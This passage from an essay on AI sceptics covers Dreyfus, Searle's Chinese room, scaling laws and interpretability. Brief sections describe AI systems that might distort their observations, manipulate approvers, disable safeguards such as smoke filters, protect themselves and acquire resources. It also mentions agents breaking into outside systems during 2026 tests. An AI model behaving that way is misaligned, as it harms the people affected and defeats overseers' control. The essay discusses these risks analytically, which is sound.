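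The table gives some of the cases Dreyfus collected between 1965 and 2007.

| Project | Early success | What followed, by Dreyfus's account |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | A working mechanical dictionary in 1954 | Five US agencies spent about $16 million in ten years without getting good automatic translation |
| Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver | Solved logic puzzles | Newell reported in 1962 that most problems of organising such programs remained unsolved, and later abandoned it |
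| Herbert Gelernter's geometry program | Proved school theorems | Gelernter expected interesting theorems in number theory by 1963; none came |
| Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT | Solved algebra problems in restricted English | No more sophisticated theory of meaning after five years |
| Ross Quillian's memory for word meanings | Stored 50 to 60 definitions | 850 definitions would have overfilled the main memory of the computers of the day |
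| Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT | Rodney Brooks's simpler, insect-like robots had worked | Reached none of its goals and went to a museum |

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who worked on Cog, told Dreyfus that the project had been making progress on all its goals but lacked graduate students. Dreyfus answered that if it had really made progress, the students would have stayed or others would have replaced them. This is a poor argument, because students also leave when money runs out or when they need to finish a degree. His better complaint was that nobody from the project had published an account of what went wrong.

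In his 2012 paper on the history of first-step fallacies, Dreyfus applied the argument to the singularity. He wrote that someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. He saw no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards AI, or that AI was possible at all. He also thought the excitement about the singularity was religious, a longing by hard-headed materialists to turn their ageing bodies into information and live for ever. He recommended that people face up to having mortal bodies, and perhaps even enjoy it.

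That may be good advice, but it concerns the motives of people like Kurzweil and leaves Good's argument untouched.

### Telling a first step from a dead end

Inferring that a project will succeed merely because it has begun well is a fallacy. But successful projects also have a first step, so Dreyfus's comparison cannot show that a particular project will fail. The first liquid-fuelled rocket, launched by the American engineer Robert Goddard in 1926, was a step towards the moon even though it rose only about 12 metres, less than the height of many trees.

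Height could not have told Goddard's rocket from a tree, but physics could. The Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the relevant equation in 1903:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

Reaching the moon takes a speed of about 11 kilometres a second. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, and ignoring gravity and air resistance, the fuelled rocket must weigh e^(11/3), or about 39, times as much as the empty one. This is very difficult for a single-stage rocket but possible for one that drops its empty stages. AI researchers had no comparable equation in 1965, so neither they nor Dreyfus could show whether their work was more like building a rocket or climbing a tree.

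Dreyfus did, however, find a good deal of the useful evidence that was available. He asked whether Quillian's store of information would grow in proportion to the number of words or exponentially, and complained that nobody had said. If the work a method requires grows rapidly, that is a warning that the method may not get much further. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking one move further ahead for each side therefore takes roughly 35 × 35 = 1,225 times as much work if the program examines everything. But the warning was not conclusive. Programmers found ways to skip most of that work, computers became much faster, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining some 200 million positions a second.

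A better test is whether the program or its programmers did the difficult part. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned solutions to logic problems by ignoring inessential changes. But they had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before they started programming. Dreyfus argued that this sorting was the insight the program was supposed to explain. The AI researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser had applied a similar test to pattern-recognition programs. They wrote that no program could yet invent the features it used to tell patterns apart, and that AI would remain "tainted with artifice" until one could.

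Deep learning passes that test, because a network learns its own features from examples. In 2012, the year of Dreyfus's paper on the singularity, such a network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that progress in games, problem solving and translation all depended on pattern recognition. By his own account, then, deep learning was a much more promising first step than the ones he had criticised. But he also doubted that inventing features was the real obstacle, and he seems to have been wrong about that.

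### Neural networks

Dreyfus always treated neural networks somewhat differently from rule-based programs. He noted in 1972 that even if the brain were a digital machine, it might be a network of randomly connected neurons, and the success of such a network would not support Minsky's methods. He and his brother later described the two approaches as rival schools, one based on logic and the other on statistics. By 1992 they welcomed the ability of a network to acquire a skill without anyone writing down a theory of it.

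They still expected that networks would not generalise the way people do. They recounted what they called a legend about an army project to train a network to detect tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted its photographs perfectly, including some not used in training, but failed on a new set. Someone then noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty woods on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Either tanks or shadows would have been a correct way to sort the training photographs. The brothers concluded that a network would share people's sense of what counts as similar only if it also shared the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation.

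Even if the tank story is untrue, the problem it illustrates is real. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify which hospital an image came from, and often did worse on images from other hospitals. But the brothers' conclusion was too strong. A network only has to generalise well enough for its task, even if it doesn't do so exactly as a person would, and language models manage this across a very wide range of subjects without a body or a brain's architecture. They may get some of the socialisation the brothers had in mind from the enormous amount of human writing they are trained on.

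DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a leading go player in 2016, came surprisingly close to Dreyfus's own description of skill. It ran on digital computers, and one part of it picked out promising moves from the look of the board, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", while another searched through what might follow, which he called "counting out".

### How the 1965 predictions scored

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, assessed Dreyfus's first paper as one of five case studies. They called his predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965, and judged that he was often right for the right reasons. He had seen that optimism about AI would fade, that ambiguity in language would be a severe problem, and that people and computers worked in very different ways. They mainly criticised him for taking his predictions to extremes. He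 had written that "the boundary may be near" and that intelligent machines would have to wait for non-digital devices. By the time of the study, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, produce understandable translations of most passages and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI experts in 1965 had reasonable grounds for ignoring an outsider who relied mainly on his own judgment, but that they should have been less certain and watched to see whether the cycle of success and stalling continued. This is perhaps a little generous to the experts, since anyone could have checked, as Dreyfus did, whether Simon's forecasts were coming true on schedule.

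A reader in the discussion *AI prediction case study 2* called Dreyfus a "stopped clock". A program that has learned nothing can be right 75 per cent of the time by always naming the class that three-quarters of the items belong to. Likewise, someone who always says that AI will fail will often be right. This is a fair worry about Dreyfus's career as a whole, and his 2012 verdict on AI supports it.

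In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus made different predictions for different tasks. He expected computers to do well at simple games, routine logic and word-for-word lookup. He expected only limited progress in chess, go and difficult theorem proving, and none in riddles, proper translation or recognising varied and distorted patterns. The order was roughly right, since computers mastered chess well before they could handle ordinary language. Go was an exception, because computers mastered it only after image recognition had improved. He was wrong about the absolute limits, since digital computers now do all of these things.

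Dreyfus also gave practical advice, which has aged better than the limits he predicted for AI. In a memorial article, *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, White (2019) recalls that Dreyfus recommended combining people with computers so that each did what it did best. Most useful AI worked this way for decades.

### The same objection to language models

Dreyfus died in 2017, a few years before language models became widely useful. Their developers can reply to his early work that they no longer write rules, because networks learn from data. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that learning avoids the trap Dreyfus identified in rule-based AI, but argues that a model only calculates relevance and does not care about anything.

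The calculation is fairly simple. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, represents each word or part of a word as lists of numbers. To calculate how much one word should affect its interpretation of another, it multiplies the matching numbers in two of these lists and adds up the results. A passage of 1,000 words has a million pairs, which a modern computer can handle almost at once. Once someone has typed in the news about the jockey's fight, the model can take it into account without a separate step to decide whether to consider it. But facts are relevant to bettors because they want to win, and the model has no stake in the race.

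Other philosophers in this tradition make a similar point about meaning. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) describes Pinell's argument, based on the work of Heidegger's student Hans-Georg Gadamer, that language models have not acquired natural language at all. Their text is fluent, but for Gadamer, language is how a community with a history deals with its world and passes on its traditions. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the models' confident falsehoods to their lack of any world for the words to be about. This may explain why a model can make things up at all, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because models with equally little access to the world differ widely in how often they do it.

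Defenders of learning from text question whether words need such a connection to the world. Reto Gubelmann argued in "Pragmatic norms are all you need" (2024) that the problem of attaching symbols to things arises only under doubtful theories of meaning, and does not apply to language models. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues more cautiously that the models avoid the problem without solving it, because people have already connected their training text to the world. This would explain how a program that has never seen a playpen can correctly answer that a toy box fits inside one.

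The two sides may disagree more about what to call the models' abilities than about what the models can do. In 1965 Dreyfus made claims that a working program could refute, and programs have since refuted several of them. If a model that cares about nothing can still pick winners as well as a good handicapper, its indifference is no longer a reason to expect it to fail. John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, had accepted since 1980 that a computer might behave exactly like someone who understands, but denied only that it would understand.

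## John Searle: a computer has no mind and so no motives

In 1980 Searle published a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese without knowing any Chinese. It became one of the best-known arguments in recent philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Searle first used it to argue that a program cannot be a mind. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book, he went further and concluded that superintelligent computers could not set out to destroy people.

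### The Chinese room

Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written a program that answered questions about simple stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers conclude that he did not eat it, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could draw similar conclusions because its programmers had given it general information about restaurants.

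Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story and also explained how people understand stories. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) called this position "strong AI" and rejected both claims. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles. The people outside call this batch a script. They pass in a second batch, which they call a story, with rules in English for matching it to the first. Then they pass in a third batch, which they call questions, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. They call the rules the program and the symbols he hands back answers. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, but after enough practice his answers are as good as a native speaker's. In a simpler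 version he told later, someone hands in symbols that mean "What's your favorite color?" and he returns symbols that mean he likes blue best, without knowing that the conversation is about colours.

If the people outside also pass in stories in English, he answers questions about them equally well, but he understands these stories. In the Chinese case he has everything a computer gets from its program, and he understands nothing. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form) but no semantics (nothing that the symbols stand for). It lacks intentionality, the property of a mental state of being about something, as a belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers.

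Searle wrote that people are machines that think, and that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He considered it a matter for experiment whether some other chemistry could have those powers, just as it is for whether anything but chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis. He denied only that the right program would be enough by itself. He wrote that nobody expects to get milk by simulating lactation on a computer, and he saw no reason to expect a mind from simulating a brain. When Searle died in September 2025, Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) overstated his position by describing the thought experiment as an argument that AI could never be conscious.

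### The system and the robot

Critics at Berkeley objected that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. They said the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head, outside the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese.

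A critic could say that the man now has two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". He thought his critics credited the system with understanding only because it gave the right answers, when the dispute was about whether right answers are enough. By that standard, he argued, a stomach might also understand things, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

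Searle was right to ask for more evidence of understanding than correct answers. But his reply assumes that the man in his thought experiment would know about any understanding inside him, which is not certain. Some people with damage to the visual cortex, for example, can point to objects they insist they cannot see.

The thought experiment also makes the program seem far smaller than it would have to be. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers and does roughly two arithmetic steps with each of them to produce one word or part of a word. A man doing one step a second would need about 11,000 years for each one. Nobody has reliable intuitions about what a system like that would understand. Searle could fairly answer that size and speed make no difference in principle, and that his opponents still have to explain how enough arithmetic becomes understanding.

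Critics at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle thought this conceded that handling symbols is not enough, because it added causal links with the world. He also thought it would not help. If the man sits inside the robot, some of his symbols come from the camera and others drive the motors, but he does not know this and still has only symbols and rules. The example shows that the man would not learn what the symbols mean. It is less clear that they would mean nothing, since a symbol that appears whenever the camera faces a hamburger has some connection with hamburgers, whether or not the man is aware of it.

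### What depends on an observer

Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but held that this had no bearing on whether they would have minds. Kurzweil had cited Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Searle responded with a "chess room", in which a man who does not know how to play chess wins by looking up symbols in a book and handing back others, unaware that they stand for chess positions. In Searle's view, Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers.

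The 1999 review also sets out the distinction on which Searle later based his case against Bostrom. He called mountains, molecules and gravity observer-independent because they exist whatever anyone thinks about them. Money, marriage and football games exist only because people have certain attitudes, so he called them observer-relative. If everyone forgot about money, a banknote would keep its chemical properties but would no longer be money.

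Searle considered a machine's computation observer-relative. When a person adds 2 and 2, the adding really happens in that person's mind. In a pocket calculator, only voltages change, and people interpret the changes as arithmetic. He applied the same distinction to intelligence. In the observer-independent sense, a person is more intelligent than a dog, but a calculator has no intelligence. People can call it more intelligent than themselves at arithmetic, but only in the sense that it gives better results.

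He applied this to both books in "What Your Computer Can't Know", which appeared in the issue of 9 October 2014. The other book was *The 4th Revolution* by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford. The argument against Bostrom runs roughly as follows:

- Computation, as Turing defined it, is the manipulation of symbols such as 0 and 1.
- No voltage is a 0 or a 1 in itself. Somebody has to assign it that meaning.
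- A machine's computation therefore exists only relative to a conscious being who could interpret it. The machine itself only passes through a series of electrical states.
- Real beliefs, desires and motives do not depend on an interpreter, and they require consciousness.
- A computer therefore has no motives, so it cannot decide to destroy anyone.

Searle wrote that computers have, literally speaking, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Levine restated the argument sympathetically in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. Levine argued that nervous systems control bodies and process data, but also produce consciousness, including desire and suffering. Engineers have built machines that control and process but none that are conscious, so on this account the best computers are no more likely to rise up than tables and chairs. Levine noted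 that Searle had not addressed the idea that consciousness emerges from complex processing. But a mouse is conscious and a laptop apparently is not, which Levine took as a sign that complexity is not what matters.

### Is computation only in the eye of the beholder?

Floridi answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think, and called them no cleverer than a toaster. But he objected to dividing everything into the absolute and the relative, because many things are relational. Whether a substance is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but some substances, such as sand, are never food. A train timetable likewise needs the right kind of message and the right kind of reader. In his published reply, Searle repeated that all information depends on conscious minds, but did not address the food example.

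The example is good, and it also applies to computation. A circuit with two inputs can be built so that its output voltage is high only when both are high.

| First input | Second input | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

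Suppose a circuit computes "and", giving 1 only when both inputs are 1, if an engineer reads a high voltage as 1. The same circuit computes "or", giving 1 when at least one input is 1, if the engineer reads a high voltage as 0. Nothing in the circuit favours either reading, so Searle had a point. According to Preston, who criticises the argument but looks for what is right in it, Searle's version of the point is that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

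But nobody can read the circuit as "exclusive or", which gives 1 only when the inputs differ and so gives each result in two of the four cases. This circuit gives one result in three cases and the other in one, and changing the labels on the wires cannot alter that. An observer can choose among a few descriptions of the circuit, but its physical behaviour excludes the rest. In a program with billions of steps, the excluded descriptions vastly outnumber the permitted ones.

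*What A Computer Can't Know, Its Owner Does* (2014), written by a software engineer, added the example of cells, which used DNA as information long before anyone existed to interpret it. Searle would presumably have called "information" a metaphor for chemistry here, but the label matters little, because that chemistry built every living thing without an interpreter.

### The debate about consciousness in 2025 and 2026

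Better performance, such as a chatbot talking fluently about its feelings, does not refute what Searle said about consciousness, because he had already granted that a computer might perform that well. In 1999 he wrote that he could not prove a computer was not conscious, any more than he could prove it of his chair. He also dismissed neural networks as "no help", because an ordinary symbol-manipulating computer can carry out any computation that a neural network can. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a blog post, treats Searle's objection as a quibble about words and asks why anyone should care what to call a machine that is already arguing the point with them, though people who wonder whether a machine can suffer do have a reason to care.

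The debate still follows Searle's lines. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) groups him with Anil Seth, who ties consciousness to the way living bodies maintain themselves, and with Lerchner, who argued in 2026 that a machine's symbols do not exist until some thinking agent divides its continuous physical activity into a fixed alphabet. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out that neither Searle nor Lerchner rules out consciousness in something that is not alive. Functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, reply that part of a machine's organisation is there whether or not anyone interprets it, as in the circuit above. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that a film of a brain is not conscious, but denies that this counts against a machine with the same causal organisation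 as a brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains why the comparison with simulation cannot settle the question. A simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator does calculate, and nobody yet knows whether consciousness is more like wetness or calculation.

### Danger without malice

Searle's claim about danger is easier to test, because it has consequences for what machines will do. He anticipated part of the objection, in passages that Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, quotes in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014). Searle asked why the right behaviour was not enough, and agreed that for many purposes it was. If a computer can fly an aeroplane, he said, nobody cares whether it is conscious. But if people fear a "maliciously motivated superintelligence", he argued, the malice has to be real, and without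 consciousness it cannot be.

The argument fails here because Bostrom's case requires only actions that reliably bring about a certain outcome, not malice, understanding or feeling. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2015, points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence takes no position on consciousness. In a note that mentions Searle by name, Bostrom adds that "true intentionality" seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle refers to neither passage in his review. MIRI was formerly the Singularity Institute, whose article Kelly had attacked in "Thinkism".

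Searle's conclusion sounds reassuring because "setting out to destroy us" is ambiguous. The conclusion follows from his premises if the phrase means acting from a conscious wish, but we can't infer from it how safe people are. It doesn't follow if the phrase means acting in ways that end in people's destruction. A heat-seeking missile has no wish to hit an aircraft, yet it turns when the aircraft turns. Its electrical states move its fins, and both are observer-independent by Searle's own definition.

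The Chinese room supports Searle's critics on this point, because anyone who accepts the thought experiment accepts that competence does not require understanding. The man inside gives perfect answers without understanding them. If the symbols he handed out were orders to a bank or an army, they would be just as effective, and he would not know that he had ruined or killed anyone.

Searle's comparison with an artificial heart supports the same conclusion. In 2014 he contrasted a computer model of a heart, which pumps nothing, with an artificial heart, which is a real pump. Ned O'Gorman, a professor of communication, objected in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that an artificial heart does not duplicate a natural one in every respect, since it cannot skip a beat in a moment of terror. But it does duplicate the one effect the patient needs. A computer's danger likewise depends on whether it can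 choose actions that work, and Searle had already granted that computers could choose winning chess moves.

Hibbard thought Searle was wrong because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Google was already working hard to make self-driving cars safe, though nobody thought the cars were conscious. Hibbard expected much greater danger from computers that ran the whole economy and kept everyone company. Such a machine might distort its own observations or alter the people whose approval it was built to seek. He also expected competition to make rivals careless about these risks.

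MIRI responded to Searle's example of Deep Blue by imagining someone trapped on a giant chessboard where a robotic knight can crush the pieces it captures. That person would care very much which moves Deep Blue chose and not at all whether it was literally playing chess. The reply also describes a 2012 accident in which code with no motives efficiently did what its programmers had not intended. Defective software at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and lost the company $440 million.

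The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, gave a general reason to expect such results. A system that pursues an objective will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme. Suppose a program divides a steelworks' budget B between production and smoke filters, and its only objective is to make as much steel as possible. If it spends f on filters and each pound of the rest buys a tonnes of steel, output is

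a × (B − f)

which is highest when f = 0. The program switches off the filters, though it has nothing against clean air. An engineer can correct this particular mistake by adding a limit on smoke, but only after noticing that the limit is missing. Like Bostrom, Russell also expected a sufficiently capable system to protect itself and acquire resources.

A defender of Searle's conclusion could argue that a machine needs consciousness to plan well enough to be dangerous. MIRI admitted that nobody could rule this out, because nobody knows what consciousness does for people. But Searle could not easily have used this defence, because he had assumed since 1980 that a machine without understanding might behave exactly like a person. A philosopher can also expect machine abilities to stay limited and still worry about them, as Ragnar Fjelland of the University of Bergen does in *Computers will not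 acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*.

Some of Searle's reasoning about motives was also too quick. He compared a person with the spell-checking program on a laptop and inferred that it never makes sense to attribute psychological states to a computer. A participant in the 2022 online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* objected that what is true of a spell-checker need not be true of every possible program. The comparison also does not show that a computer could never have "motivation" in the minimal sense Bostrom needs, a steady tendency to act so as to bring about some outcome.

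### Who is responsible

A better argument for Searle's position than the one he made is that talking about what machines want can make us overlook the people who built them and put them to work. Searle's review did not reassure O'Gorman, who thought people already behaved as though computers had beliefs and desires. Levine concluded that people should concentrate on the harm humans do, with or without computers.

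Treating a computer as an agent can obscure the responsibility of the company that runs it, and companies have tried to take advantage of this. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for wrong advice its chatbot had given a customer about a refund. The tribunal remarked that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay. At Knight Capital, a technician had failed to install new code on one of eight servers, and the firm later paid $12 million to settle charges that it had lacked proper safeguards. A headline about an algorithm that went mad would have left out both the technician's mistake and the charges against the firm. Searle's insistence that the machine has no motives directs attention to the firm and its motives.

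But who is to blame for a disaster is a separate question from how likely it is. A firm can be fully responsible for a program that it cannot stop in time. The engineer who replied to Searle in 2014 agreed that machines want nothing, but pointed out that companies and governments can supply the goals. A company has to pursue its objectives whoever works there, and it will replace its staff with machines, one job at a time, as the machines become better at each job. In the end, no individual machine wants anything, but together the machines run an organisation that people may no longer be able to control. Developers were answerable for the AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, but this did not prevent the break-ins.

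## Did AI need a science of the mind?

Searle's argument would stand however capable computers became. The other sceptics made forecasts about what computers could do, and most of them assumed that people would have to understand thinking before they could build a machine that did it. Allen and Greaves stated this assumption outright. In a short comment for *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special report, Hofstadter put the singularity centuries away because he thought life and intelligence were far more complex than its supporters believed. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write a formal theory of everyday understanding, while Pinker held only that more processing power would not make up for missing ideas.

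### Learning by prediction

In the autumn of 2012, a year after Allen and Greaves published their essay, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The Toronto team's neural network was wrong on 15.3 per cent of the photographs, and the next-best entry was wrong on 26.2 per cent.

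No one had programmed a description of a leopard into the network. It held about 60 million adjustable numbers, initially set at random. During training, it assigned each photograph a probability for every category, and a formula measured how far these probabilities were from the correct label. The program then used calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each number slightly would reduce the error, and adjusted them all accordingly. After about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs, the first layer responded to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to more complicated patterns. The researchers had chosen the number and type of layers but had not designed these detectors.

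Language models learn in nearly the same way, except that the text supplies the answers. The model reads a passage and gives each possible next word a probability. If it gave the word that actually follows a probability p, its error is −ln p, which is 4.6 for a probability of 1 per cent, 0.69 for 50 per cent and 0.11 for 90 per cent.

Predicting words can require something like intelligence, even though the task may sound trivial. A model can put a high probability on the right number after "17 × 24 =" only if that sum appeared in its training data or it has some way to multiply. A large collection of text contains far too many sums, arguments and plots for a model to memorise them all, so training favours settings that let it work out the next word. Its developers need a measure of error and a way to reduce it, but not a theory of arithmetic or conversation.

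### A regular fall in error

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how this error depended on the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power used in training. When none of the three held the others back, they found a simple power law:

error = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

C is the computing power and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11 per cent. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power. Later versions of the law add a minimum error, because no model can predict text perfectly.

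These returns were poor but dependable. Developers could train a few small models, fit a line to the results and estimate the error of a much larger model before paying to train it. Allen and Greaves had objected that knowledge of the brain advances by unpredictable discoveries, but training larger models improved software fairly smoothly and drew on little of that knowledge.

Though the law predicts a model's error, it doesn't predict which abilities will come with a lower one. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the errors of successive models. On OpenAI's own computer code, the average error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If these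 are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next piece of code rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these levels of error.

Prediction error is also an incomplete guide to ability. After this first stage, called pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, compared the pretraining error of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures.

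| Model | Pretraining error | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but came third on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from OpenAI's graph that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and from reasoning models.

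This complicates the story that models became cleverer simply by getting bigger, but it doesn't support Allen and Greaves's argument. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. In mathematics or programming, that may be just an answer key or a test that the code must pass, so developers did not first have to find out how people reason.

### What AI took from brain science

AI owes something to the study of the mind. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, argue that today's models owe much of their success to connectionism, a framework from cognitive science that explains thought using networks of simple connected units. Connectionism dates back to at least the 1940s. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early learning network in the 1950s, and another psychologist, David Rumelhart, helped popularize the modern training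 method in 1986. The layered design of image networks goes back to studies of the visual cortex in cats.

The field did need some ideas about brains, but these were rough, and it had most of them decades before Allen and Greaves wrote. Allen and Greaves had asked for much more, a scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and later worked on the brain, complained in 1989 that real neurons were unlikely to use the training method, but engineers kept it because it worked.

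Some brain scientists now borrow ideas from AI. Al Bayan's *أدمغتنا تحلل رموز اللغة كما تفعل نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports on a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by researchers at Baylor College of Medicine, Rice University and elsewhere, who looked in people for something similar to the way language models use context. They recorded single neurons in ten people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains for treatment, as the patients listened to about 45 minutes of a storytelling podcast. Neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, responded to a word's position in the sentence and its relation to earlier words as well as to its meaning. The sample is small, and similar responses don't prove that brains and language models work the same way. Still, the researchers drew their hypothesis from working AI, whereas the expectation in 2011 was that brain science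 would explain how to build it.

### Models that work and that nobody can fully explain

The complexity brake does describe what happened when people tried to understand these systems. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its answers, have advantages that no neuroscientist has. They can read every number in the network, record every artificial neuron, switch off any part and run the same input repeatedly. They still don't fully understand how these networks work, so a complete wiring diagram is not enough for understanding.

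*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes how researchers tried to find concepts inside neural networks. They first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, such as a neuron that was active whenever the model dealt with cats, but did not find such a neat match. In 2023 they had more success looking for combinations of neurons. If neurons 1 and 2 together stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair" and 2 and 3 for "bread", a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. With 10,000 neurons, there would be almost 50 million pairs.

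The method gave clear results on an artificially simple network of 512 neurons, where it found a combination of neurons that seemed to represent God. Its results on real language models were disappointing. Different teams got different maps of the same model, and the "God" combination might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. For practical work such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well as the maps. This is roughly what Allen and Greaves would have predicted, since the explanation became harder to find with each step towards the real system.

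Two leading teams have since lowered their aims. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully but had found this difficult. The team now prefers research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because the company urgently needs to know why its models sometimes misbehave. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them, though Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

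In October 2026, however, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the early results. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" had one main function. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), thought the work important but denied that it meant interpretability was about to be solved. Even if Cammarata is right, a list of what each part does would not by itself explain how billions of parts produce an answer.

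Neuroscientists have had the same trouble. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) describes many complex behaviours that have resisted mechanistic explanation, and suggests that the field may need a new idea of what "understanding" means. Allen and Greaves's view that a mind is hard to explain has therefore held up well. They went wrong in assuming that the same difficulty would hold back the building of AI. Language models worked for years while their builders could not explain them. There is still no equivalent science of the models themselves, so a science of the mind could hardly have been a condition for building them.

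### How much was processing power?

Pinker's remark about pixie dust raises the question of how much of the progress came from computing power and how much from better methods. Researchers can now partly answer it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early measurement, found that by 2019 researchers could match the accuracy of the winning network of 2012 with 44 times less computing. Gains in hardware and in methods multiply, so a tenfold gain in each would let a developer do a hundred times as much for the same money.

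For recent models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute at about five times a year for the models that use most of it, and the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at roughly two to six times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the second figure from 1,324 scores that 179 models had obtained on 38 tests. They placed all the models on one scale of capability, and found that among models with the same training recipe it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power:

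capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much computing helps, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

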